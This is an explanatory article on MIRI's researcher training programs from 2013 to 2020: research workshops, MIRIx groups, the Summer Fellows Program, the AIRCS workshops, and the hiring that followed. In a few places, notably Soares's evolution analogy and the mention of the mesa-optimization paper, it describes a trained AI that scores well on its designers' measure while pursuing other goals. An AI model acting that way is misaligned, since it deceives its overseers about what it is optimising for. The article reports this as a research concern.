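# The end of MIRI's researcher training programs around 2020 and the programs that followed

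## What was MIRI, and why did it train its own researchers?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, its staff worked on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. From 2015 to early 2020, MIRI ran training programs for people who might take up this research, together with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques in residential workshops. The main ones were a yearly summer program for mathematicians and a series of short workshops for programmers. Both stopped in 2020. From 2021, other people set up small programs, some with similar aims.

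Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. Around 2013 its leaders gave up most of this public work for mathematical research. One reason, given by a speaker in *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was that technical progress had to start "since no one else will". MIRI (2024) reports that the institute scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and its staff turned to policy and public communication in 2023.

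CFAR was a separate organisation with close ties to MIRI. In 2018 CFAR's president, Anna Salamon, sat on MIRI's board and helped run some of MIRI's recruiting events.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023, used evolution to explain why alignment might be hard. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet it produced human beings who want ice cream and video games and who use birth control. Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a system's internal numbers bit by bit to improve its performance. Soares feared that this procedure could also yield a system that scores well on the designers' measure while it pursues something else. He thought such a mismatch could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its makers. Specifying what the designers want is also difficult.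 An extract from MIRI's first technical agenda in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* treats "beneficial behavior" as too hard to specify directly, so a system would have to learn reliably what to value.

### Agent foundations

That first agenda, from 2014, gave its name to agent foundations, the research MIRI is best known for. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Soares recalled in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a public question session in 2016, that he, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benja Fallenstein drafted the agenda when they were MIRI's only full-time researchers.

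MIRI's researchers use the term "embedded agency" for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts in. An AI system acting in the real world has to model something larger than itself, and that model has to include the system. Textbook models of rational choice instead treat the agent as separate from its environment, with fixed channels for observation and action between them. This fits a Go program well, because the program is not on the board and no move can alter its code.

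The textbook picture fails even in a simple case. Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and has a full description of the situation, including its own code. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars", then takes the note with the best proven result. In standard logic, an "if" statement whose first half is false counts as true. So if the program will take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Logicians can construct programs that find a proof of this statement first, take the five because of it, and so make the statement true. Such a program makes no logical error, but it lacks a workable notion of what would happen if it acted otherwise, which the textbook models did not need. MIRI (2017) listed such counterfactuals among the things researchers must formalise once the boundary between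 agent and environment is gone.

Other problems in the agenda have the same source. Classical probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which is impossible for a reasoner smaller than its world. *Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's best-known result, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In 2017 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted the agenda into four problems, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018): how an embedded agent should decide, how it can model the world from inside, how it can safely hand tasks to another agent, and how it can keep its parts from working towards goals of their own.

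### Deconfusion

Soares called the purpose of these results deconfusion, by which he meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". None of them shows an engineer how to build a safe AI system, and he did not claim that they did. His example of deconfusion was infinity. A child may ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out coherent concepts, which a student of twenty can now learn without being Cantor's equal. Soares thought that people were still as confused about terms such as "optimization" as mathematicians were about infinity around 1700. On this view, logical induction was valuable because, a few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could have written down any theory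 at all of how to be unsure about mathematics.

Deconfusion research fitted poorly into universities. Logic, probability and decision theory are academic subjects, but computer science departments rarely asked how their own products might cause a catastrophe, and hardly any technical research agendas discussed the question. The work was also hard to publish. Soares knew of no AI venue where researchers could report having become a little less confused, and he observed that such findings tend to sound obvious once stated. In 2018 he counted only three other dedicated alignment teams, one at a university (the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley) and two at companies (OpenAI and Google DeepMind).

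A degree therefore didn't teach the subject, and MIRI couldn't use one to tell who would be good at it. MIRI did not require a PhD. For agent foundations, it wanted a very close match in "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, and it found that only an unusual sort of mathematician had that taste. MIRI's staff could learn little about it from a transcript, so they looked for it by doing research with people.

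### Workshops and study groups

MIRI's training programs began with research workshops. Twelve people attended a three-week workshop in April 2013, five of them throughout. The organisers wanted to learn which open problems were tractable and, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, which researchers were likely to contribute in future. The guest list that MIRI (2013) published in advance included Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna, Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley, all of whom later joined MIRI's staff.

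The workshops produced mathematical results as well as personal contacts. Results from the earlier workshops had been slow to reach even draft form, so participants in the December 2013 workshop set aside time during and just after it to write rough drafts, as Fallenstein (2013) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. They produced seven short reports. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Soares, who would be running the institute within two years, as an author.

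These were small gatherings of people who mostly knew each other. The attendees MIRI (2014) announced for the seventh workshop, in May 2014, were all veterans. The workshops could still lead to a job. A candidate would usually attend one, then perhaps do some paid research part-time, and only then discuss a full-time post. MIRI's *Research Workshops* names thirteen people for a three-day meeting in November 2016. Seven were not yet on the staff, and four of those had joined by the end of 2017. That is a high rate, but MIRI invited people it already rated highly, and it may have decided to hire some of them beforehand. The workshops were better at testing researchers who had already found the subject than at producing new ones.

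Through MIRIx, MIRI tried to reach more people by reimbursing the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organised their own meetings. A MIRIx workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers together, scribbling on a whiteboard and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. Sometimes a MIRI researcher attended the first meeting in person or by video. MIRI said openly that it wanted more people to think about the problems, and that it wanted to find people to invite to its own workshops and to hire. It lists MIRIx groups in fifteen places, including Oxford, Prague, Tel Aviv, Canberra and Kagoshima.

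MIRI's research team also wrote a handbook for these groups, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which MIRI (2019) released in March of that year. Near its start, the guide describes an iron cube one metre on each side. About 150 people could lift its weight, but only about ten can get a hand on it. The researchers meant that too few people were in contact with the alignment problem, and that MIRI should not become the bottleneck or the authority on how to think about it.

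They therefore advised newcomers not to study everything in the field before trying to add to it, because there is always more to read. Instead, a group should write down what confuses its members, pick the question that interests them most, and restate it until it becomes something definitely true or false. Members should read papers when they need them to work on the question. The guide recommends that fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, centre on existing material. It also splits a conversation between a "transmitter", who tries to explain a half-formed idea, and a "receiver", who restates it, asks for precision and holds back criticism until the proposal is clear. The researchers said that much of MIRI's own progress came about in a similar way. They based this on experience and had not tested it in a trial, and they described their models of group dynamics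 as "half-baked".

When the guide appeared, MIRI reported that groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver were starting up or becoming more active. MIRI now states on its MIRIx page that the scheme "has been discontinued as of 2024", but gives no reason.

### The new research of 2017 and the decision not to publish

By then MIRI's needs had changed. In early 2017 its senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, might arrive sooner than they had thought. They based this partly on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had overtaken the best professionals within months without any great conceptual advance. According to *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI planned to spend the year on very preliminary new lines of research and to keep that work private until at least late 2017.

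The new directions grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The aim was still deconfusion, but researchers would now write software to test their intuitions instead of relying on proofs alone. The most ambitious theme was to find a basis for optimization other than gradient descent, one that people could understand and align from the beginning. Another was to build parts of a thinking system whose workings would be transparent. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that mathematicians tend to like because its programs resemble formal definitions. Soares gave no technical details. He conceded that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work and that the case for it rested mainly on abstract arguments. MIRI began to scale these directions back in 2020.

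This research mattered for recruitment because engineers could do it. Soares wrote that it seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so a capable programmer could make progress without the rare taste that agent foundations demanded. MIRI also had more money to hire with. It raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, with about 42 percent coming from cryptocurrency donors. A year earlier, it had employed seven technical researchers and planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 (MIRI, 2016). In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI planned to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from about $1.9 million to $3.5 million in 2019. By December 2019 it had hired eight, and a ninth was on the way (MIRI, 2019).

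In November 2018 Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. His main worry was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, makes a computation more trustworthy without speeding it up, so a similar insight would be safe to publish. Probability theory cleared up a confusion, but machine learning later grew out of it. Soares did not think anyone could tell in advance which kind MIRI would find.

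He also had a psychological reason. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they said they thought more freely at closed retreats. This evidence is thin because it consists of self-reports from MIRI's researchers, including Soares.

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks, starting with MIRI having "a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers". Before the policy, an outsider could post a partial solution to a published problem on MIRI's research forum and get a response, which helped each side learn about the other. With the new directions, a programmer could not read the work before deciding whether to move to Berkeley for it, as MIRI required for the projects it found most exciting. MIRI also had no outside contributions to judge. It was looking for programming ability and what it called value alignment, a shared commitment to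 its mission, but a technical interview tests only programming ability. Soares promised to work hard to offset this problem, and most of the remedies he offered were ways to meet: a conversation with staff, an internship, a workshop or a summer program.

MIRI preferred to judge people in person before it adopted its secrecy policy, and had used workshops to do so since 2013. Much of its agent foundations research also stayed public. But the policy removed the main alternative to judging people in person just when MIRI wanted to hire programmers quickly and had few contacts among them. It already had the MIRI Summer Fellows Program for mathematicians, which had started in 2015. In 2018, MIRI and CFAR started the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops for programmers.

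## What happened at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program?

CFAR announced the MIRI Summer Fellows Program at the end of April 2015, when many students had already planned their summers. It would run the program that July only if it found at least fourteen good participants. Applications were better than the organisers had feared, and the first edition ran from 7 to 26 July. According to CFAR's 2017 case studies of its own impact, CFAR taught the program and MIRI paid for it.

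CFAR had its own reason to take on the program. People liked its ordinary workshops, but its staff wanted to show that their teaching could get someone working on an important problem. They set aside most of their other goals for 2015 and wrote a lot of new teaching material. They looked for participants with mathematical ability and knowledge but set no formal requirements, and they expected people with different strengths to teach each other. Attendance was free, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel costs.

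The second edition was shorter, running from 19 June to 3 July 2016. In *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016), MIRI called it "smaller and more focused" and again offered free room and board. In *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety*, CFAR advertised it to people with strong mathematical backgrounds who wanted to do technical safety research. Fourteen people attended, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016).

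By 2018 the program had grown again. That year it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program and ran for 18 days, from 27 June to 14 July. The organisers planned for 20 to 24 participants, plus CFAR instructors and MIRI researchers (*AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*). A reader who wanted to attend pointed out that the dates clashed with three major AI conferences. The organisers replied that academic calendars and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to consider the conferences when scheduling the next year's program. The clash probably put off machine learning researchers more than mathematicians.

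The fifth edition took place from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Applicants had far more notice than in 2015. Applications closed on 31 March, MIRI staff interviewed the finalists once or twice over Skype, and the organisers promised an answer by the end of April. Food and lodging were still free. Participants had to stay on site for the whole program, with no appointments in other cities and no large deadline just afterwards.

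### The four skills

CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* lists four skills that the organisers wanted to improve. The first was "doing rationality inside a human brain", CFAR's usual subject, which meant learning what drives human thinking so that a researcher can allow for biases and is less likely to gloss over a confusion. The year before, the organisers had described this skill as the content of CFAR's introductory workshops plus some advanced material for its alumni. CFAR's case studies include a researcher who uses this kind of habit when she gets stuck. She asks herself "Why do I even think this is possible?" and examines the intuitions that come up, which often gets her moving again.

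The second skill was epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate beliefs, and especially the part MIRI called deconfusion. Participants were to practise noticing gaps in arguments and asking why they believed what they did, above all when they made predictions about AI. In 2018 the organisers had instead referred to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. Their example of a confusing subject was anthropics, which concerns what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. The word "deconfusion" was new in the 2019 list, probably because Soares had published his essay on it in November 2018.

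The third skill was knowing the field's open questions, the main disagreements among leading researchers, and the arguments on each side. Participants were supposed to learn to follow the reasoning behind a proposed alignment scheme and judge it for themselves. The organisers also promised a "breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective", so participants learned about the field's disagreements from people who held strong views on them. In 2018 this part had been about forecasting, with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the reference.

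The last skill was generating research, which meant finding a good question, working out which approaches were promising, sharing the results, and watching one's own thinking throughout. The 2018 organisers had been more specific about the mathematics. According to *AI Summer Fellows Program*, they planned crash courses in three topics from agent foundations: reflection (how a system reasons about itself), logical uncertainty and decision theory.

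It is hard to tell how much of this the participants learned. One person who attended in 2015 doubted that anyone had gained new skills there. This participant thought people had encountered new ideas, changed some opinions and made social connections, and that this was more than enough to explain why MIRI hired some of them. Soares, who had called the program a "resounding success", replied that he did not claim it had developed the skills of even the median participant. He thought turning one very talented person into an alignment researcher in three weeks was success enough. CFAR had devised a before-and-after measure of how useful its participants were, but found it too unwieldy to use regularly, so there was little evidence to settle the disagreement.

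### Two weeks in June 2016

MIRI's recap of the 2016 program gives the clearest outline of how participants spent their time. In the first week, they had a four-day CFAR retreat, a day off, and a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda. In the second, they worked together on research topics for three days, had another day off, and finished with three days of mixed activities. That accounts for 14 of the program's 16 days, and the other two may have been for arrival and departure.

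In the last three days, participants practised forecasting in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies why some people predict events better than others. They discussed security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail under attack instead of checking that it works in normal use. They also had one-to-one conversations with MIRI researchers and planned future research and collaborations.

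CFAR's material took up more days than the joint research did. This fits MIRI's description of the program's main purpose, which was to develop problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions and to give an "immersive crash course" in MIRI's active projects. MIRI treated hiring as a further benefit, and had already hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 edition. Scott Garrabrant, whom it hired after that edition, had made progress on MIRI's problems as a graduate student at UCLA before he attended.

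### Research with MIRI's staff

MIRI compared the three days of joint work to its research workshops. Participants worked with MIRI's researchers on unsolved questions, and both sides found out whether they wanted to continue. MIRI advertised the 2016 edition as a research retreat where its staff and "potential collaborators" could get to know each other.

One documented exchange of this kind was about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In December 2018 the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, who had treated learning and decision-making as separate problems, came to think that a theory of decisions should begin with how an agent learns. This turned him against updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making any observations. He discussed the change with Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the 2019 program and wrote a post called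 "The Commitment Races Problem". In December 2019 MIRI quoted Demski as saying that the post captured "a good chunk" of his reasons.

The problem resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. Both therefore want to commit first, and if both do, they crash. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems could face the same incentive and commit themselves before working out the consequences. The worry applies to updateless decision theory because an updateless agent has, in effect, committed to a complete plan in advance.

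Demski did not say when or where he and Kokotajlo had talked, so the idea may have predated the program. Kokotajlo published the post on 22 August 2019, the program's writing day.

### The AI Alignment Writing Day

On the writing day, everyone at the program had the whole day to write posts about ideas they had been thinking about. They published the posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and most of them also on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, organised the publication. According to Pace's *Announcement* (2019), participants could write whatever they liked, and the aim was to practise the skills needed for "forum participation as a research strategy". Forum publication suited deconfusion research, for which Soares had found no academic venue.

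The first writing day, on 10 July 2018, produced 28 posts, which Pace later collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019). The second produced 34 posts in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (Pace, 2019). LessWrong averaged five or six posts a day at the time.

Some regular readers objected to getting so many posts at once. One warned that each post would get less attention than usual, which might discourage newcomers from writing again. That reader also kept switching between posts, felt anxious about welcoming the new writers properly, and suspected that the comments were worse as a result. Another proposed that everyone flip a coin to decide whether to publish that day or the next.

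Pace agreed it would be better to spread the posts out, but the program had too little time left for several days of writing. He also thought a delay would spoil the exercise. Most participants weren't used to publishing online, and he compared waiting to putting off an email you're nervous about sending. If they published immediately, they could get feedback in person as well as on the forum. To make up for the crowding, he promised roundups that would each feature three to five of the posts again.

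The posts received uneven attention. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists 32 posts besides Pace's own announcement. Over the following six years, half of them drew seven comments or fewer, while three drew more than forty. Demski's "Troll Bridge" drew the most. MIRI's staff wrote posts alongside the participants, so the totals overstate what the newcomers produced.

Many of the posts continued MIRI's own research. MIRI's original method of logical induction works like a market, in which traders bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. John Wentworth proved that any system meeting the definition of a logical inductor can be represented by such a market, with exactly the same prices. Other posts presented unfinished work. Donald Hobson represented propositional logic as a graph, in which proving a theorem means finding a path through equivalent statements.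 He wanted to use it for counterfactuals, the problem behind the five- and ten-dollar notes, but told a reader that he had not finished that part.

MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) called the 2019 program "very successful" and named six posts as highlights of the writing day. They included Kokotajlo's "The Commitment Races Problem" and a second post in which he argued that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals even if AI improved gradually. Another was Wentworth's "Embedded Agency via Abstraction", about how an agent can model a world larger than itself by leaving information out. Wentworth went on to make abstraction the centre of his research. Demski's use of the commitment races post is also evidence that at least some of the day's writing mattered to other researchers. MIRI's praise is weaker evidence, since it was judging its own program a month after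 it ended.

The 2018 writing day may be connected to a more influential work, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Four of the paper's five authors (Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant) had published posts on the writing day, 11 months before the paper appeared. The paper analysed the case in which a trained system is itself an optimizer, which it called mesa-optimization. Soares's comparison of AI training with evolution describes a similar situation.

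The summer program brought most of the paper's authors together in 2018, but that does not show that the paper began there. Its authors thank fourteen people by name on the title page but do not say there that it grew out of the program. Hubinger writes in his CV that he had the idea, organised a research group and began the paper during an internship at MIRI, and he lists his attendance at the summer program in 2018 and 2019 separately. He dates the internship to May to August 2017, the same months as a job at Google, so one of these dates may be a mistake.

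### How the program differed from the AIRCS workshops

In their 2019 call for applications, the organisers compared the Summer Fellows Program with AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), their workshops for programmers. MIRI and CFAR staff ran both, and both combined CFAR's reasoning techniques with material on AI safety. The summer program ran for two weeks once a year, while AIRCS workshops ran for five days about every two months. The summer program had more mathematics and less computer science than AIRCS.

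The organisers aimed the summer program at people interested in the separate problems within embedded agency. Participants needed time to learn these problems before working on them, which may be why the program was longer. This focus also made the program more useful for MIRI's public, mathematical research than for the engineering work MIRI had begun in 2017. By December 2019, MIRI was typically finding its hires and candidates for job trials through AIRCS. MIRI said the summer program played a similar role for mathematicians, and it was considering a shorter format for 2020.

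## How did the AIRCS workshops teach and recruit?

CFAR had held one similar workshop before AIRCS, "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), in September 2016. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, funded it. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) lists the recommended grant as $111,757 and reproduces Salamon's proposal to train 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and stay in touch with them afterwards. Salamon argued that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement about AI alignment, and that leaders in the field had made progress by practising how to overcome them.

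The event was a standard CFAR workshop plus a final day of discussion about AI alignment. It apparently had 23 participants, about half as many as Salamon had planned for.

AIRCS began in February 2018, with MIRI as co-organiser and a slightly different team. Groups were smaller, at about 15 people, which left more time for one-to-one conversation. The organisers kept changing the content, and by about the start of 2020 they were spending a larger share of the time on AI risk and on the reasoning errors that tend to come up when people discuss it. One organiser explained these differences in a comment on *AIRCS Workshop*, a long account by Arthur, an applicant whom MIRI turned down after he had attended. Arthur said his own workshop had about 20 participants.

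Published figures differ on how often the workshops ran. In December 2019 MIRI reported eight workshops for that year and planned ten for 2020. Eight is the best figure for 2019, because the other two sources give only rough rates. The organisers of the 2019 summer program wrote that there was a workshop about every two months, or six a year, and the comment on Arthur's post gave about nine a year since February 2018. For 2018 there is only this range of six to nine. The figure of nine may include the more technical workshops held for people who had already attended AIRCS.

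### Why MIRI wanted Haskell programmers

MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives the example of functional programmers. They build software out of mathematical functions, which always give the same output for the same input and cannot change data that other functions rely on. This makes it easier to work out what a program will do.

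Haskell is a functional programming language with a strict type system. A type describes the kind of data a function takes or returns, and the computer rejects a program whose types do not fit. Some related languages have dependent types, which can express much more detailed claims, such as that a sorting function always returns a list in the right order. If such a program passes the check, the programmer has in effect proved the claim.

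This way of working was close to how MIRI hoped to do its research. Soares told potential applicants that they would get clear feedback, such as "did my code type-check?" or "do we have a proof?" In December 2019 MIRI invited applications from programmers who love "hunting for the most appropriate abstractions", and wrote that experience with dependent types was useful for its work.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who had been recruiting since late 2017, gave a more practical reason. MIRI's programmers used many unusual Haskell abstractions, which made people who understood them faster and more accurate but slowed down those who found them hard to learn. MIRI also had few managers, so engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on and how. Shlegeris had come to think that small differences in ability led to large differences in output, and that MIRI had to be pickier than he had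 first thought. He added that engineers who were excellent in other ways might become good hires if MIRI had more people to manage them.

MIRI did not formally require Haskell and hired some people who didn't know it. Shlegeris still thought it might be worth taking a job as a Haskell programmer just to become a stronger candidate. He felt awkward about this advice because it prepared people for a single employer.

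MIRI's main link to these programmers was Edward Kmett, a well-known author of Haskell software who joined the institute in 2018. Kmett helped recruit through his contacts, and thought he had attended eight to ten AIRCS workshops. He said he went partly to find out which ways of talking about AI safety worked with the computer scientists and mathematicians he knew. He worried that he would give them a wrong impression of MIRI if he had not prepared.

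According to Soares, the workshops were open only to people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily deems" to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Most of the others at Arthur's workshop were mathematicians rather than computer scientists, and he knew of an economist with a doctorate who had been invited. Participants' knowledge of AI safety also varied widely. One was writing a PhD on a related subject, while others were completely new to it and had come out of curiosity.

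### Four days in Bodega Bay

Participants paid nothing, and MIRI promised to cover travel from anywhere in the world. They met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and then travelled two hours to CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, a former bed and breakfast. Arthur's workshop lasted four days and five nights, which may be why different announcements list the length as four, four and a half, or five days.

Most sessions lasted 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks. The staff taught a half, a third or a quarter of the participants at a time and repeated the class for the others. They kept changing the groups so that everyone met. The evenings were for games, a night hike or more conversation. Participants could also offer sessions, which at Arthur's workshop included some coding in Haskell and a lecture on category theory and quantum circuits. He found the small talk was often far more technical than the classes.

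Many of the classes taught CFAR techniques rather than material about AI. In one technique, double crux, two people who disagree look for a claim that would change either person's mind if that person turned out to be wrong about it. Participants then practised on a problem of their own, either about AI or about their lives. The instructors often ran out of time before helping everyone.

The workshops also included circling, a group conversation in which people try to notice and say what they are feeling and thinking at that moment, and may also discuss the conversation itself. Arthur took part in two small circles on the first two days and a long one with the whole group on the third. The staff told participants that circles could differ as much as pieces of music do, which he found "extremely strange and dubious" because it gave him no way to tell whether he was doing the exercise correctly.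 Another participant asked why they were spending time on this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

The classes on AI covered forecasting, researchers' different ideas of where the technical problems are, and possible research paths. Arthur describes one session in detail, a talk by Shlegeris on when human-level AI might arrive. Shlegeris started by multiplying the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire, then compared the result with the number, speed and memory of computer processors. As Arthur remembered it, the comparison implied that a supercomputer of the time should be able to simulate a human being, and that, if the estimate included all living creatures, a future supercomputer should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life.

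Shlegeris then asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur replied that a simulation would also need the environment and the interactions between brains. He did not voice his more basic objection, that enough computing power does not produce a working simulation unless somebody knows how to write one. The talk reminded him of students he had taught in introductory programming, who asked why their program did not work when he could not see why they had expected it to. The exercise trained much the same skill as the summer program, finding the gap in an argument about AI, but it gave participants little guidance on which gaps mattered.

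Some of the teaching was about coping with the subject. In one class Salamon asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it could help someone build dangerous AI sooner, or that people might panic and be unable to act. Arthur also came away with a rule against giving details about AI safety to anyone who had not asked for them. Salamon later replied that this was her own habit, with exceptions, and that AIRCS had no such rule.

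This caution may have made the case for AI risk harder to learn. Arthur asked a MIRI researcher why there was no lecture on how soon advanced AI might arrive, and the researcher did not want to be the one to tell everyone that they would die within a few decades. So Arthur asked staff members one by one why they put the chance of a catastrophe within a century at 2 percent or more. One thought AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from human-level ability. Another expected researchers to reach it by simulating brains if other methods stalled. Arthur doubted that companies or universities would pay for the slow basic research this might need. By the end he understood better why the staff disagreed with him, but he still did not know what he could do to help.

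Soares described the aim of the four-day workshops as getting very capable computer scientists together "to try to fathom AI risk". MIRI and CFAR did not expect a single workshop to turn a newcomer into an alignment researcher. In her reply to Arthur, Salamon listed four outcomes that the organisers considered good: some people went straight from a workshop to MIRI, some came back several times over months or years as they learned about the field, some did safety research elsewhere, and some realised that the work did not suit them. Arthur heard at the workshop that alumni would be a useful reserve if the field ever needed many researchers quickly.

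### From an online quiz to a job trial

Arthur had worked as a postdoctoral researcher on logic and automata theory. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can, to apply to MIRI. Arthur applied, although he did not belong to the movement and was not strictly a software engineer.

Arthur first took an online multiple-choice quiz run by Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers for employers, and found it very easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he talked about his background and said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and he was surprised that this did not end his application. The second call was technical, with questions on computer science and theory and a short programming exercise. He got some answers wrong, including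 one about Coq, a language with dependent types.

MIRI wanted to meet him before making a decision, so the interviewer then invited him to an AIRCS workshop. The interviewer also gave him a two-day programming project, and MIRI paid him for all 14 hours. He earned more in two hours than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. Shlegeris later wrote that a software contractor in the San Francisco Bay Area would have earned more, and that the project was unusually difficult.

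Arthur did not understand why MIRI had invited him to the workshop before it knew how he had done on the project. Shlegeris answered that he had thought Arthur would very likely do well, as he did. MIRI already had fairly good evidence that Arthur could program, and at the workshop it could see how he reasoned about AI risk and got on with the staff.

Shlegeris had become more willing to offer candidates an internship or a trial before a permanent job, partly to find out whether they would do well with so little supervision. Successful candidates therefore did not usually go straight from the workshop to a permanent job, and a long time could pass between meeting a promising engineer and hiring them. In December 2019, MIRI counted one person on a six-month trial among its research staff.

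The quiz was also a hurdle. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, Viktoriya describes applying from Russia in February 2020. Triplebyte told her she had done "particularly well", but Shlegeris rejected her the same day. He included a list of tasks that could get her back into the process, each of which looked like about a week's work. According to her earlier post, *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), she completed eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Shlegeris told her she had impressed him, but the pandemic interrupted MIRI's hiring before she got an interview.

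Her second chance fits Shlegeris's statement that MIRI decided whom to hire "on an extremely flexible, case-by-case basis". This flexibility also made the process slow for some applicants. A former staff member who had handled applications commented on Viktoriya's post that MIRI kept a record of them but, as far as the commenter knew, never set targets for how quickly or how often staff replied. Candidates staff did not know how to assess could wait a long time, and some never got an answer. The former staff member thought it was better for everyone to reject applicants with a list of tasks, as Shlegeris did, than to leave them waiting.

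### Internships and paid retraining

Before AIRCS, MIRI used internships to assess engineers. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* advertised paid placements of two to three months, and MIRI planned to try out many more people than it would hire. Interns would reproduce recent machine learning papers, then build quick tests of ideas about AI alignment. In December 2017, as it prepared to expand its research staff, MIRI added a note that it was now less interested in interns and wanted engineers who could work full-time.

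The internships continued on a small scale. MIRI took six interns in the summer of 2018, and Soares recommended the internships mainly to mathematicians interested in agent foundations. Programmers could still be considered, since Arthur hoped to get an internship in 2019.

MIRI's AI Safety Retraining Program was for programmers who first needed time to learn about AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for it in June 2018 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2018). The money was for stipends and guidance, so that programmers could leave their jobs for three to six months and prepare for a new career. Shlegeris managed the program, and by late 2019 it was giving people grants to study machine learning for three months. This study was more useful for safety jobs elsewhere than for MIRI's own new research, which did not focus on deep neural networks.

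### A rejected applicant's account

Arthur went to Bodega Bay to find out how to help with AI safety, understand why people thought the risk was so high, get an internship so that he would have a salary again, and enjoy California. He thought he had mostly succeeded in enjoying California and partly succeeded in understanding why people thought the risk was so high. About half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote to him that MIRI had decided not to "move forward with you right now".

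His main complaint in *AIRCS Workshop* was that he could not treat the event as a retreat and a job interview at the same time. In the circles, he understood that he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who might hire him. The CFAR classes asked him to work on a personal problem, and one of his biggest was that he needed a job. The instructor who helped him with it might later give MIRI an opinion of him. On the last day, he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop while still waiting for the result of his application.

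A MIRI staff member told Arthur to think of the event as a place to socialise and perhaps make contacts. Arthur believed that the staff were sincere and that nobody was taking notes on him, but he did not think this changed what the workshop was for him. On a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris about the problem and suggested warning applicants in advance that some activities would be awkward. He also said it would be easier for him if he already had an answer, then quickly added that he was not asking for one. In his post, he admitted that this last remark was dishonest. He was fairly sure he would be turned down and would have liked to know, but feared that asking would hurt his chances.

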